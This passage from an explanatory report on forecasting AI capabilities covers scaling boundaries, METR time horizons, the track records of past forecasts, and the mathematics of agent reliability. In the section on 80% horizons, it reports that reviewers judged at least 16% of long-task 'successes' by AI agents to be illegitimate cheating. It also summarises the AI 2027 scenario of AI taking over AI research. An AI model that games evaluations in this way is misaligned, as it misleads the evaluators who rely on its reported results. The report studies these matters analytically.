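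Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score a developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and the best available post-training. Their data came from about 5,000 models on a public leaderboard and more than 2,000 others they tested themselves, released between 2022 and March 2026.

For each benchmark they drew a boundary that 98% of models at a given level of compute should stay below. They avoided the single best score because a few odd results would have distorted it. The boundary is an S-shaped curve:

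boundary = y + H / (1 + e^(−(a + b × log C)))

where C is pretraining compute, y is the lowest level, H is the height of the rise, and a and b set its position and steepness. The fitting procedure penalises a boundary 49 times as heavily for being a point below a model's score as for being a point above it, which pushes the curve up to the 98% level.

They then divided the leaderboard into four periods, from mid-2022 to March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next.

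| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Boundary in later periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following exact instructions | 83% | moved somewhat |
| BBH | varied reasoning tasks | 70% | stable |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge in many subjects | 56% | stable |
| MATH Level 5 | hard competition maths | 54% | kept rising |
| MuSR | reasoning in several steps over long texts | 54% | stable |
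| GPQA | expert-level science | 42% | stable |

A budget of 10^24 FLOP is about a twentieth of GPT-4's. "Stable" means that the share of new models below the old boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%, so at most about 4% exceeded it. Similarly, few of the models that Zhang's group tested itself beat the old boundaries, except in maths, where the gains came mainly from models trained with a lot of compute.

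The boundary for maths probably moved because post-training improved. Models that had only been pretrained were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it in maths and instruction following, so better post-training had much more room to raise those scores. In a separate fit, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable maths score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in their data, while the attainable MMLU-Pro score rose from 15% to 52%. That fit holds the number of parameters fixed but not the compute, so some of both increases may come from training small models on more text.

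The study makes a good case that compute limits how well a model can score on knowledge tests. Its evidence that scores can be predicted accurately is weaker. In the following period, the S-shaped boundary missed the intended 98% by 2.2 points on average, while a flat line that ignored compute missed it by 3.6. The boundary also describes the best models, so a typical model with the same compute may score far lower.

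### Why a hundredfold increase is different

Zhang's group deliberately avoided extrapolation by testing each boundary only at levels of compute that both the old and the new models covered. Their results therefore show that a curve can hold for a new generation of models of similar size, but not that it holds for models a hundred times larger. The Apple team extrapolated by a factor of 6.7 at most, and Hu's group by a factor of five within a run.

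S-shaped curves are especially risky to extend, because small models reveal little about where the curve will level off. Here are two invented curves, one that eventually reaches 100% and one that never gets past 45%:

| Compute, relative to the largest model tested | Curve with a ceiling of 100% | Curve with a ceiling of 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 10% | 10% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 19% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
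| 10 | 46% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 42% |

On a test with a thousand questions, luck can easily shift a score by a point, so results from the three models tested so far aren't enough to show which curve is right. The curves' forecasts differ by 8 points at ten times the compute and by 21 at a hundred times. OpenAI avoids this ambiguity in its HumanEval formula, and the Apple team in its main formula, by assuming that enough compute leads to a perfect score. That assumption may be reasonable for short programming problems, but the Apple team also offers a version with a lower ceiling for benchmarks that contain mistakes.

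A model trained with a hundred times the compute is also unlikely to be just a larger copy of its predecessor. Its developer may have to repeat text or find new kinds of data, and will almost certainly change the training methods. Compute probably explains less than half of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, so a forecaster in 2023 with a perfect scaling curve for GPT-4's methods would still have failed to predict most of the gain. Zhang and colleagues note that new training methods could also raise their boundaries, and that they would notice only when later models exceeded those boundaries.

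How far a forecast extrapolates matters less for a benchmark on which current models already score 90%, because the score can rise by at most 10 percentage points, but such a forecast is also not very informative. For tasks that no current model can do, there is no trend in scores to extrapolate, so forecasters have to rely on partial progress, related tasks or their own judgement.

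## What were such models expected to do, and how have the forecasts fared?

The best-known forecasts from 2023 to 2025 underestimated progress more often than they overestimated it, most clearly in mathematics. Forecasters predicted the growth of compute and overall ability fairly well, but were worse at predicting when a particular ability would arrive. No current method can predict that for a model trained with another ten or a hundred times the compute.

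### Mathematics came early

In June 2023 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt published *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, a description of the language model he expected in 2030. He started from what GPT-4 could do and extrapolated trends in compute, data and methods. He expected the model to be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics, and to work about five times as fast as a person. He also expected its developer to have enough chips for copies of the model to do 1.8 million years of human work in a few months.

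In *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025), David Owen of Epoch AI extrapolated investment, power and benchmark scores. Owen expected that by 2030 AI would write complex scientific software from a plain-language description and help mathematicians turn rough proof sketches into formal proofs.

The mathematics in both forecasts arrived years earlier than predicted. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. About 42% come with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. At least three of the results are of the kind that could earn a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Each result cost roughly $100 to $1,000 in computation.

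OpenAI's model was much less reliable than these successes suggest. It made publishable progress on roughly one in eleven of the 4,000 or so problems it attempted. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days and repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics.

Steinhardt's forecast of speed also looks accurate. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks they complete. His forecast for coding is harder to score, because the best models can finish some week-long programming tasks but fail at others.

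### Counting orders of magnitude

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute was growing about 3.2-fold a year, and that better methods were equivalent to another 3.2-fold increase each year. Over the four years to the end of 2027, each would contribute a factor of about 100. Allowing for uncertainty, he expected effective compute, which combines the two, to reach between a thousand and a million times GPT-4's.

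He then compared GPT-2 to a preschool child and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, and argued that another jump of that size should produce a model that could do the work of an AI researcher. He also expected large gains from what he called "unhobbling", which included reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tool use.

The compute forecast has held up well. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had about 45 times GPT-4's raw compute. If methods improved between fourfold and sixfold a year, its effective compute was roughly 6,000 to 24,000 times GPT-4's, which is within the forecast range more than a year before the forecast date. The forecast was also right that much of the progress would come from outside pretraining.

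The analogy is harder to judge because "high-school student" describes a person whose abilities rise together, while a 2026 model can prove a new theorem and still be bad at choosing a research question. Whether such a model can do an AI researcher's job depends on which parts of the job count, and his deadline for that forecast is a year away.

### Forecasting from the calendar

In February 2025 Pimpale, Højmark, Scheurer and Hobbhahn made a much more specific prediction in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They tested how well six forecasting methods would have predicted the scores of 38 existing models. For their main forecast, they used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which summarises people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and then used that rating to predict its benchmark score.

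They applied this to three benchmarks for *agents*, meaning models that use tools to act over many steps: SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software), Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research). They expected the best agents to solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026, and simple agents built with little effort to solve 54%.

Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast for the best agents was slightly too high, though still good for a prediction made almost a year ahead. The lower forecast is hard to score because developers usually publish results from their best set-up.

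This method uses a model's release date instead of its training compute. The date stands in for chips, data, training methods and everything else that improves over time, so the forecast can be accurate without showing how much any of them matters. It would also fail if the usual pace of improvement changed.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *time horizon* measures a model in human working time, which is easier to interpret than a benchmark percentage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has four steps:

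1. Skilled people do each task while METR times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR can't get reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a test run.
2. An AI agent attempts every task, usually six times, and a program scores the attempts.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that curve crosses 50%.

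The curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, α reflects the agent's ability and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

Suppose an agent has an α of 4.2 and a β of 0.6. Its horizon is 2^7 = 128 minutes. The curve gives it a 95% chance of success on a four-minute task, 66% on a one-hour task and 24% on an eight-hour task.

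The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and all have answers that a program can check, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can do anything a person can do in two hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

### A trend that sped up

METR's first paper on time horizons, from March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month.

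The doubling time has since shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts it at about 3.6 months by November 2026 and reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | GPT-4's horizon, doubled every seven months |
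|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | about 1 h 40 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | about 2 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | about 4 h 15 min |

Assuming a 40-hour work week, Astra's horizon is about 600 times GPT-4's and nine times what the original trend would give. The last row is the least comparable because METR changed its task set in 2026. At the current pace, the horizon would reach one month around mid-2027, almost three years before METR's deadline.

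Not every forecast of fast progress came true. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, as companies scaled up RL and got very large training runs to work. GPT-5's horizon was just over a quarter of that. He noted that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had not produced a very large jump. He counted GPT-5 among them, though it probably used less compute than GPT-4.5.

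### Overtaken within weeks

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, has published one of the clearest records of a failed forecast. On January 14, 2026, she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40. The older trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but she had raised her estimate because progress might have accelerated.

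On February 20, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with a time horizon of about 12 hours. Five weeks into Cotra's forecast, the best model had already reached half the horizon she predicted for December. In early March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast felt much too conservative, and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

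Astra's work week is close to the upper end of her January range and well short of her revised guess. She may have overcorrected, but the measurements are too imprecise to be sure. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's task set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. When a model fails at so few of the longest tasks, there is little evidence of the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Many of the longest tasks also had estimated human times instead of measured ones.

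From May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

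The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers, but models did much worse when success depended on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasts based on the time horizon therefore apply mostly to well-defined technical work.

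### Is the curve really exponential?

An exponential curve and the first half of an S-shaped curve look almost the same. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data on the 15 leading models up to November 2025. The fitted curve was steepest on June 6, 2025, which would mean growth had already begun to slow.

New data soon refuted that curve. An S-shaped curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. Since this one had to pass close to GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, its ceiling could hardly be above five hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6, which came 11 days after the date on the preprint, was 12 hours, and even the bottom of its wide interval was slightly above five hours.

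Ge and colleagues also offered a second, more interesting model:

horizon = base ability × (1 + c × reasoning ability)

Each ability follows its own S-shaped curve, and c is a constant. Base ability rises first and levels off. Growth then comes from reasoning ability, and because the two are multiplied, the total can look exponential for years. In the fitted model, growth in reasoning ability would begin to slow in June 2026, and the forecast would diverge from METR's in July. The horizons reported in November show no such slowdown.

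Ge and colleagues' underlying argument is better than their forecasts. If exponential growth comes from a series of separate advances, it continues only as long as new ones arrive, and we can't tell from past data whether they will. Pretraining improved sharply again in 2026, just when gains from reasoning were due to run out under their model. They presented their curves as a plausible alternative, fitted to very little data, and said that continued exponential growth was also plausible.

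Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether a doubling of the time horizon always represents the same amount of progress, though they don't dispute the exponential trend. METR assumes in its formula that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log2(t) in the formula with a flexible curve and fitted it to data from 228 tasks and 26 models.

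The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly more difficult for an AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart. The curve predicted success on tasks left out of the fit better than a straight line did on all 12 measures, and the improvement was greatest for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

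*BRIDGE* (2026) found that a linear fit between task difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take explains 81% of the variation across the whole range of METR's tasks, so the flat stretch is a local exception to a trend that generally holds.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to the horizons from the straight-line method. The chart therefore seems to track ability well, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading. GPT-4's four minutes are particularly affected, so the 600-fold increase from GPT-4 to Astra is rough. The minutes could also be misleading for longer tasks, because there is no particular reason why the straight line should continue beyond the 30 hours that the old task set covered.

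Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect individual models' horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with uncertainty about those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error could shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to better engineers, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they should and could affect the doubling time.

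The claim that horizons have been doubling every few months is therefore safer than the claim that a particular model has a 12-hour horizon.

### One scenario, two verdicts

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI taking over AI research. Its authors and a critic scored its predictions within two weeks of each other in November 2026 and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

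Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) found in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that events were five months ahead of the scenario. They relied on METR's estimates that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. The group now expects AI systems that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. In August, its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave such systems only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

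Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario's task lengths with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the tasks in the scenario were more than 100 times as long as the ones models could actually complete.

Both can be right, because they scored different parts of the scenario. AI can greatly speed up research by doing many short tasks under supervision, even if it can't complete a long project alone. But *AI 2027* expected faster research and the ability to complete long projects to go together, so its success on one measure supports the rest of the scenario less than it otherwise would.

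### Tying the horizon to compute

All the horizon trends so far are measured over calendar time. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to account for compute as well. They assumed that a model's horizon depends on its training compute and its methods, and that companies find better methods by using compute to run experiments. Both compute and the horizon grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Under their assumptions, the horizon's growth rate must then be proportional to that of compute.

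With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, as it has in the largest training runs, a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to a horizon about 5.5 times as long. If compute growth then slowed to about 2.2-fold a year, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale, the horizon would double every 14 months.

In this theory, slower compute growth slows progress because it means both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, Whitfill and his co-authors estimated that models would complete month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests.

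This is the most direct forecast of what a compute slowdown would do, but it assumes that AI will not speed up AI research enough to drive progress without more compute, and evidence from 2026 casts doubt on that assumption. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes METR's finding that Anthropic's capability index rose about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the year before. METR attributes most of the continuing speed-up to AI automation.

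Compute is only one source of progress, so Cotra reasons that methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so AI would have to multiply their labour by more than that. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, it would have to do so by a factor of four to nine, or about ten now that the easiest ideas are gone. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. Outsiders can't check much of this, because METR's public report omits most of the evidence its authors found most informative.

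If Cotra is right that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, and compute still grows fivefold a year, then ten times the compute would go with a horizon 27 times as long, instead of 5.5 times. This ratio seems to depend on who or what does the research, so a value fitted to 2019–2025 may not be much use for forecasting 2027.

### Abilities at each level of loss

Pachocki has suggested which abilities emerge at which levels of pretraining loss. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. Useful long chains of reasoning appeared much earlier, with o1, whose base model had a loss close to GPT-4's 0.91.

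OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 by November 2026. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, the company would reach 0.70 around February 2027 and 0.68 around the end of March. At the 2022 to 2025 pace, it would reach 0.70 in spring 2028 and 0.68 in spring 2029.

It is much less clear what the models will be able to do when they reach those losses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, objected in a post quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The objection is strong, because OpenAI matched a loss of 0.76 with new mathematics only after seeing the mathematics. The window from 0.68 to 0.70 is a real prediction, but "transformative" could describe so many abilities that almost any impressive result would seem to confirm it.

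Models with the same loss also become more capable over time. Ivanov found that among open models with the same pretraining loss, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores, with a 95% range of 35 to 75%. A model that reaches a loss of 0.70 in 2028 should therefore be noticeably better than one that reaches it in 2027. Loss is still informative, and Raschka finds it striking how well it tracks the performance users perceive. But it is better for measuring general progress than for predicting when particular abilities will appear.

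More compute alone may not even bring the loss into the window. If the corrected Chinchilla formula still holds and the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.60, GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would fall from 0.761 to 0.71 with ten times the compute and to 0.67 with a hundred times. If the irreducible loss is 0.70, it would fall only to 0.74 and 0.73. OpenAI has not published enough to show which value is closer to the truth.

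### What another 10 or 100 times would bring

The estimates in this table use the relationships that have held so far:

| Measure | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible pretraining loss | falls by 34% | falls by 56% | same methods, enough good text |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | about 9 points more | about 19 points more | the slope from Meta's Llama models still applies |
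| 50% time horizon | 5.5 times as long | 30 times as long | methods improve alongside compute as in 2019–2025 |

The first row deserves the most confidence, because loss has followed formulas of this kind over many orders of magnitude. The main risk is a shortage of good text. The gain in index points will probably be substantial, but its size is uncertain by at least a third, because results differ between Llama generations and the largest Llama model was trained with only about twice GPT-4's compute. The third row is little more than an illustration, and unlike the other two, it includes the effect of better methods.

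Forecasters can't use these numbers to predict reliably whether a model will, for example, design useful experiments or run a software project alone. They can expect further gains on well-defined work with checkable answers, since those trends have continued through several changes of method. METR has only just begun to measure progress on work that depends on judgement, so there is no trend to extend for that kind of work.

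Another difficulty is how long a further hundredfold increase in training compute would take. From Astra, that would mean a run of almost 10^29 operations. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, the first run of that size will finish in mid-2029. At 2.5-fold growth, it would finish in late 2031. Even in the faster case, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would multiply effective compute by a further factor of about 170 over the same period. More than half of the increase in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, would then come from methods that nobody has invented yet.

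## How consistently do capable models succeed?

Even the strongest models often fail at tasks they can do, so the tasks they can do dependably are much shorter than their time horizons suggest. In METR's tests in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, meaning it had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person that long. It had an 80% chance only on tasks of about 70 minutes. Both lengths have grown quickly from one model to the next. Nobody has measured the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, but estimates for a model with a 12-hour horizon range from less than one minute to about ten minutes.

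### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

When a model attempts the same task k times, *pass@k* is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A model that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts (pass@8), but has only a 43% chance of succeeding all eight times (pass^8). Pass@8 matters to a programmer who can test eight versions and keep one, while an airline whose agent has to handle eight similar refund requests needs every attempt to succeed, so it cares about pass^8.

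Repeated attempts at a task are usually not independent. A model has the same gaps in its knowledge on every attempt, and an instruction that misled it once will probably mislead it again. METR reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose the model had a 50% chance of success on each task in the mixed group. Half of all its attempts would succeed, and it would succeed eight times in a row on about 33% of all tasks. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, that figure would be 0.4%. The model's pass@8 would be about 67% instead of 99.6%, so retrying would help much less than the simple formula predicts.

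The same pattern holds across METR's data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. A user can therefore learn a lot from a few trial runs about whether a model can handle a particular task, but much less about other tasks of the same length.

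### How small errors add up

Errors compound over the steps of a long task, as they do over the tokens of a long answer. If a model gets each of n steps right with probability p, it gets them all right with probability p^n.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find how many steps a model can complete with a given chance of success, s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

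A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. On a benchmark of single steps, this gain is less than one percentage point and could easily look like the end of progress, even though the model can complete tasks ten times as long.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task and that one mistake makes the whole task fail. Many real tasks let the model correct its mistakes. A coding agent, for example, can run its program, see an error message and fix the bug.

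### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data. He measured a task's length in human working time instead of steps, and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of it. If T50 is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

success = 0.5^(t/T50)

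Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so T50 is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Taking logarithms gives the longest task that an agent can complete with probability p:

t = T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For 80%, this is 0.223/0.693 = 0.32, or about a third of the 50% horizon. For 99%, it is 0.01005/0.693, or about 1/69.

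| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task if the 50% horizon is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3.1 | 3 h 52 min |
| 90% | 1/6.6 | 1 h 49 min |
| 99% | 1/69 | 10 min |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 1 min |

To do 12-hour tasks with 99% reliability, the agent would need a 50% horizon 69 times as long, or about six more doublings. That would take about three and a half years at METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months, or just under two years at the pace Faisal reported for late 2026, one doubling every 3.6 months. Each further "nine" of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes another 3.3 doublings.

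Ord found that the half-life model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From that, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15.

### How the model compares with METR's 80% horizons

The half-life model overestimates success rates on short tasks. It predicts that 80% horizons will be about three times shorter than 50% horizons, but METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that they were four to six times shorter. The gap is at least as large for newer models. The horizons below are METR's measurements, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* in October 2026.

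| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life model | 80% horizon measured | Ratio of measured horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 1 h 35 min | 49 min | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 1 h 54 min | 66 min | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 3 h 52 min | 70 min | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h | 2 h 4 min | 90 min | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 1 h 50 min | 54 min | 6.3 |
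| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h | 5 h 36 min | 3.1 h | 5.6 |

In METR's first paper, the 50% and 80% horizons grew at nearly the same pace, doubling every 207 and 204 days respectively. Opus 4.6 seemed to break that pattern. Its 50% horizon was 2.4 times that of Opus 4.5, released three months earlier, but its 80% horizon was only 1.4 times as long. If that had continued, models would have kept getting better at occasionally finishing very long tasks without becoming much more dependable on shorter ones.

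It did not continue with Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon was 2.7 times that of Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 figure is also very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 27 to 170 minutes, and a value near the top would make the model's 50% horizon about four times its 80% horizon, which is an ordinary ratio. Cheating may also have widened the gap, because false successes on the longest tasks raise the 50% horizon more than the 80% one. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate.

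This is weak evidence that the two horizons are diverging permanently. METR still describes the trends as very similar and expects horizons at higher reliability to grow in much the same way. But according to Metavert, as of October METR had not published an 80% horizon for any frontier model newer than Mythos Preview, so nobody can check whether this holds for the strongest models of late 2026.

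### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

Ord changed his mind about the constant failure rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, now favours a curve with one more number, c:

success = 0.5^((t/T50)^c)

If c is 1, this is the half-life model. If c is below 1, an agent's risk of failing is highest at the start of a task and falls as the task goes on. The estimates were below 1 for every model, and mostly about 0.6. For people doing the same tasks, c was about 0.37, so their success rate falls more slowly than the models' as tasks get very long.

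A lower c raises the success rate on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a c of 0.6, the 99% horizon is 37 seconds, compared with ten minutes under the half-life model. METR's own curve gives about three and a half minutes if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% one. The three curves can differ this much at the 99% horizon even when they all pass close to the same data in the middle of the range.

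METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and because faulty tasks would distort the result. If two tasks in a hundred are impossible to pass, a perfect agent scores only 98%.

Zhao objects that these curves can't show how the risk of failure changes within a task, because they compare different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent's failure rate is constant within each task, and the agent succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks and 29% of eight-hour tasks. A single half-life fitted to the one-hour tasks would predict only 7% success on the eight-hour tasks. The combined curve therefore makes the agent seem less likely to fail the longer it works. Ord had acknowledged this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

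Repeated runs should help separate the two explanations. Under a constant failure rate, four one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one four-hour run, so the task length at which an agent has even odds of succeeding four times in a row should be four times shorter than the length at which it has even odds of succeeding once. An analysis that Zhao cites found it to be only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Taken at face value, this means that risk rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's conclusion.

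That reading assumes that the first hour of a long task is as easy as the same work given as a separate one-hour task. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open reasoning models, using an artificial task whose steps a program could check. When the task had twice as many steps, the models did worse on the first steps every time. The largest cause seemed to be the longer lists of material in the prompt. Long tasks may therefore be harder from the start, and METR's data alone can't show how the risk of failure changes after that.

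### When earlier mistakes cause new ones

Researchers can avoid mixing easy and hard tasks by making one kind of task longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this with nine models over 10,664 runs. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, a geometric decline fit best, meaning that each additional step lowers the chance of success by the same percentage. That supports the half-life idea, at least for steps of a similar kind. In the other eight, performance dropped off at a threshold. Strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length, so testing them only on shorter tasks would not reveal the drop.

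Sinha and colleagues tested models on a simple task that required almost no planning or knowledge. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller open models they tested, had less than a 50% chance of keeping the total correct through 15 turns when it answered without reasoning first.

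Larger models lasted much longer, but their accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more mistakes the history contained, the more new ones the models made. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. It may happen because another wrong sum is the most likely continuation of a text full of wrong sums.

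With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100, so the length of the conversation alone did little to lower their accuracy. Their accuracy still fell when the history contained mistakes. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show this decline, even when every earlier answer was wrong. RL may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Their context also left out their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have made each turn more independent. Deleting the history also reduced the decline in models without reasoning.

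Reasoning also helped models do more steps in one turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not manage more than six additions with 80% accuracy. With reasoning, the results were:

| Model | Additions in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied accuracy per addition |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |

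The last column assumes constant accuracy, and a change in the second decimal place of that accuracy changes the result a lot. More training compute doesn't explain the ranking. Grok 4 was probably trained with far more compute than GPT-5 but completed less than a fifth as many additions.

The experiment is well controlled but narrow. An ordinary program would never make these mistakes, and a model with access to one should use it. Self-conditioning also appeared in more realistic agent benchmarks, including web shopping, so it isn't only a quirk of adding numbers. The models tested were from 2025, and the result for reasoning models suggests that the effect should be weaker in their successors.

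### Reliability as a separate measurement

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous to define 12 measures of reliability in four groups:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions and use similar amounts of time and money.
- **Robustness:** whether performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
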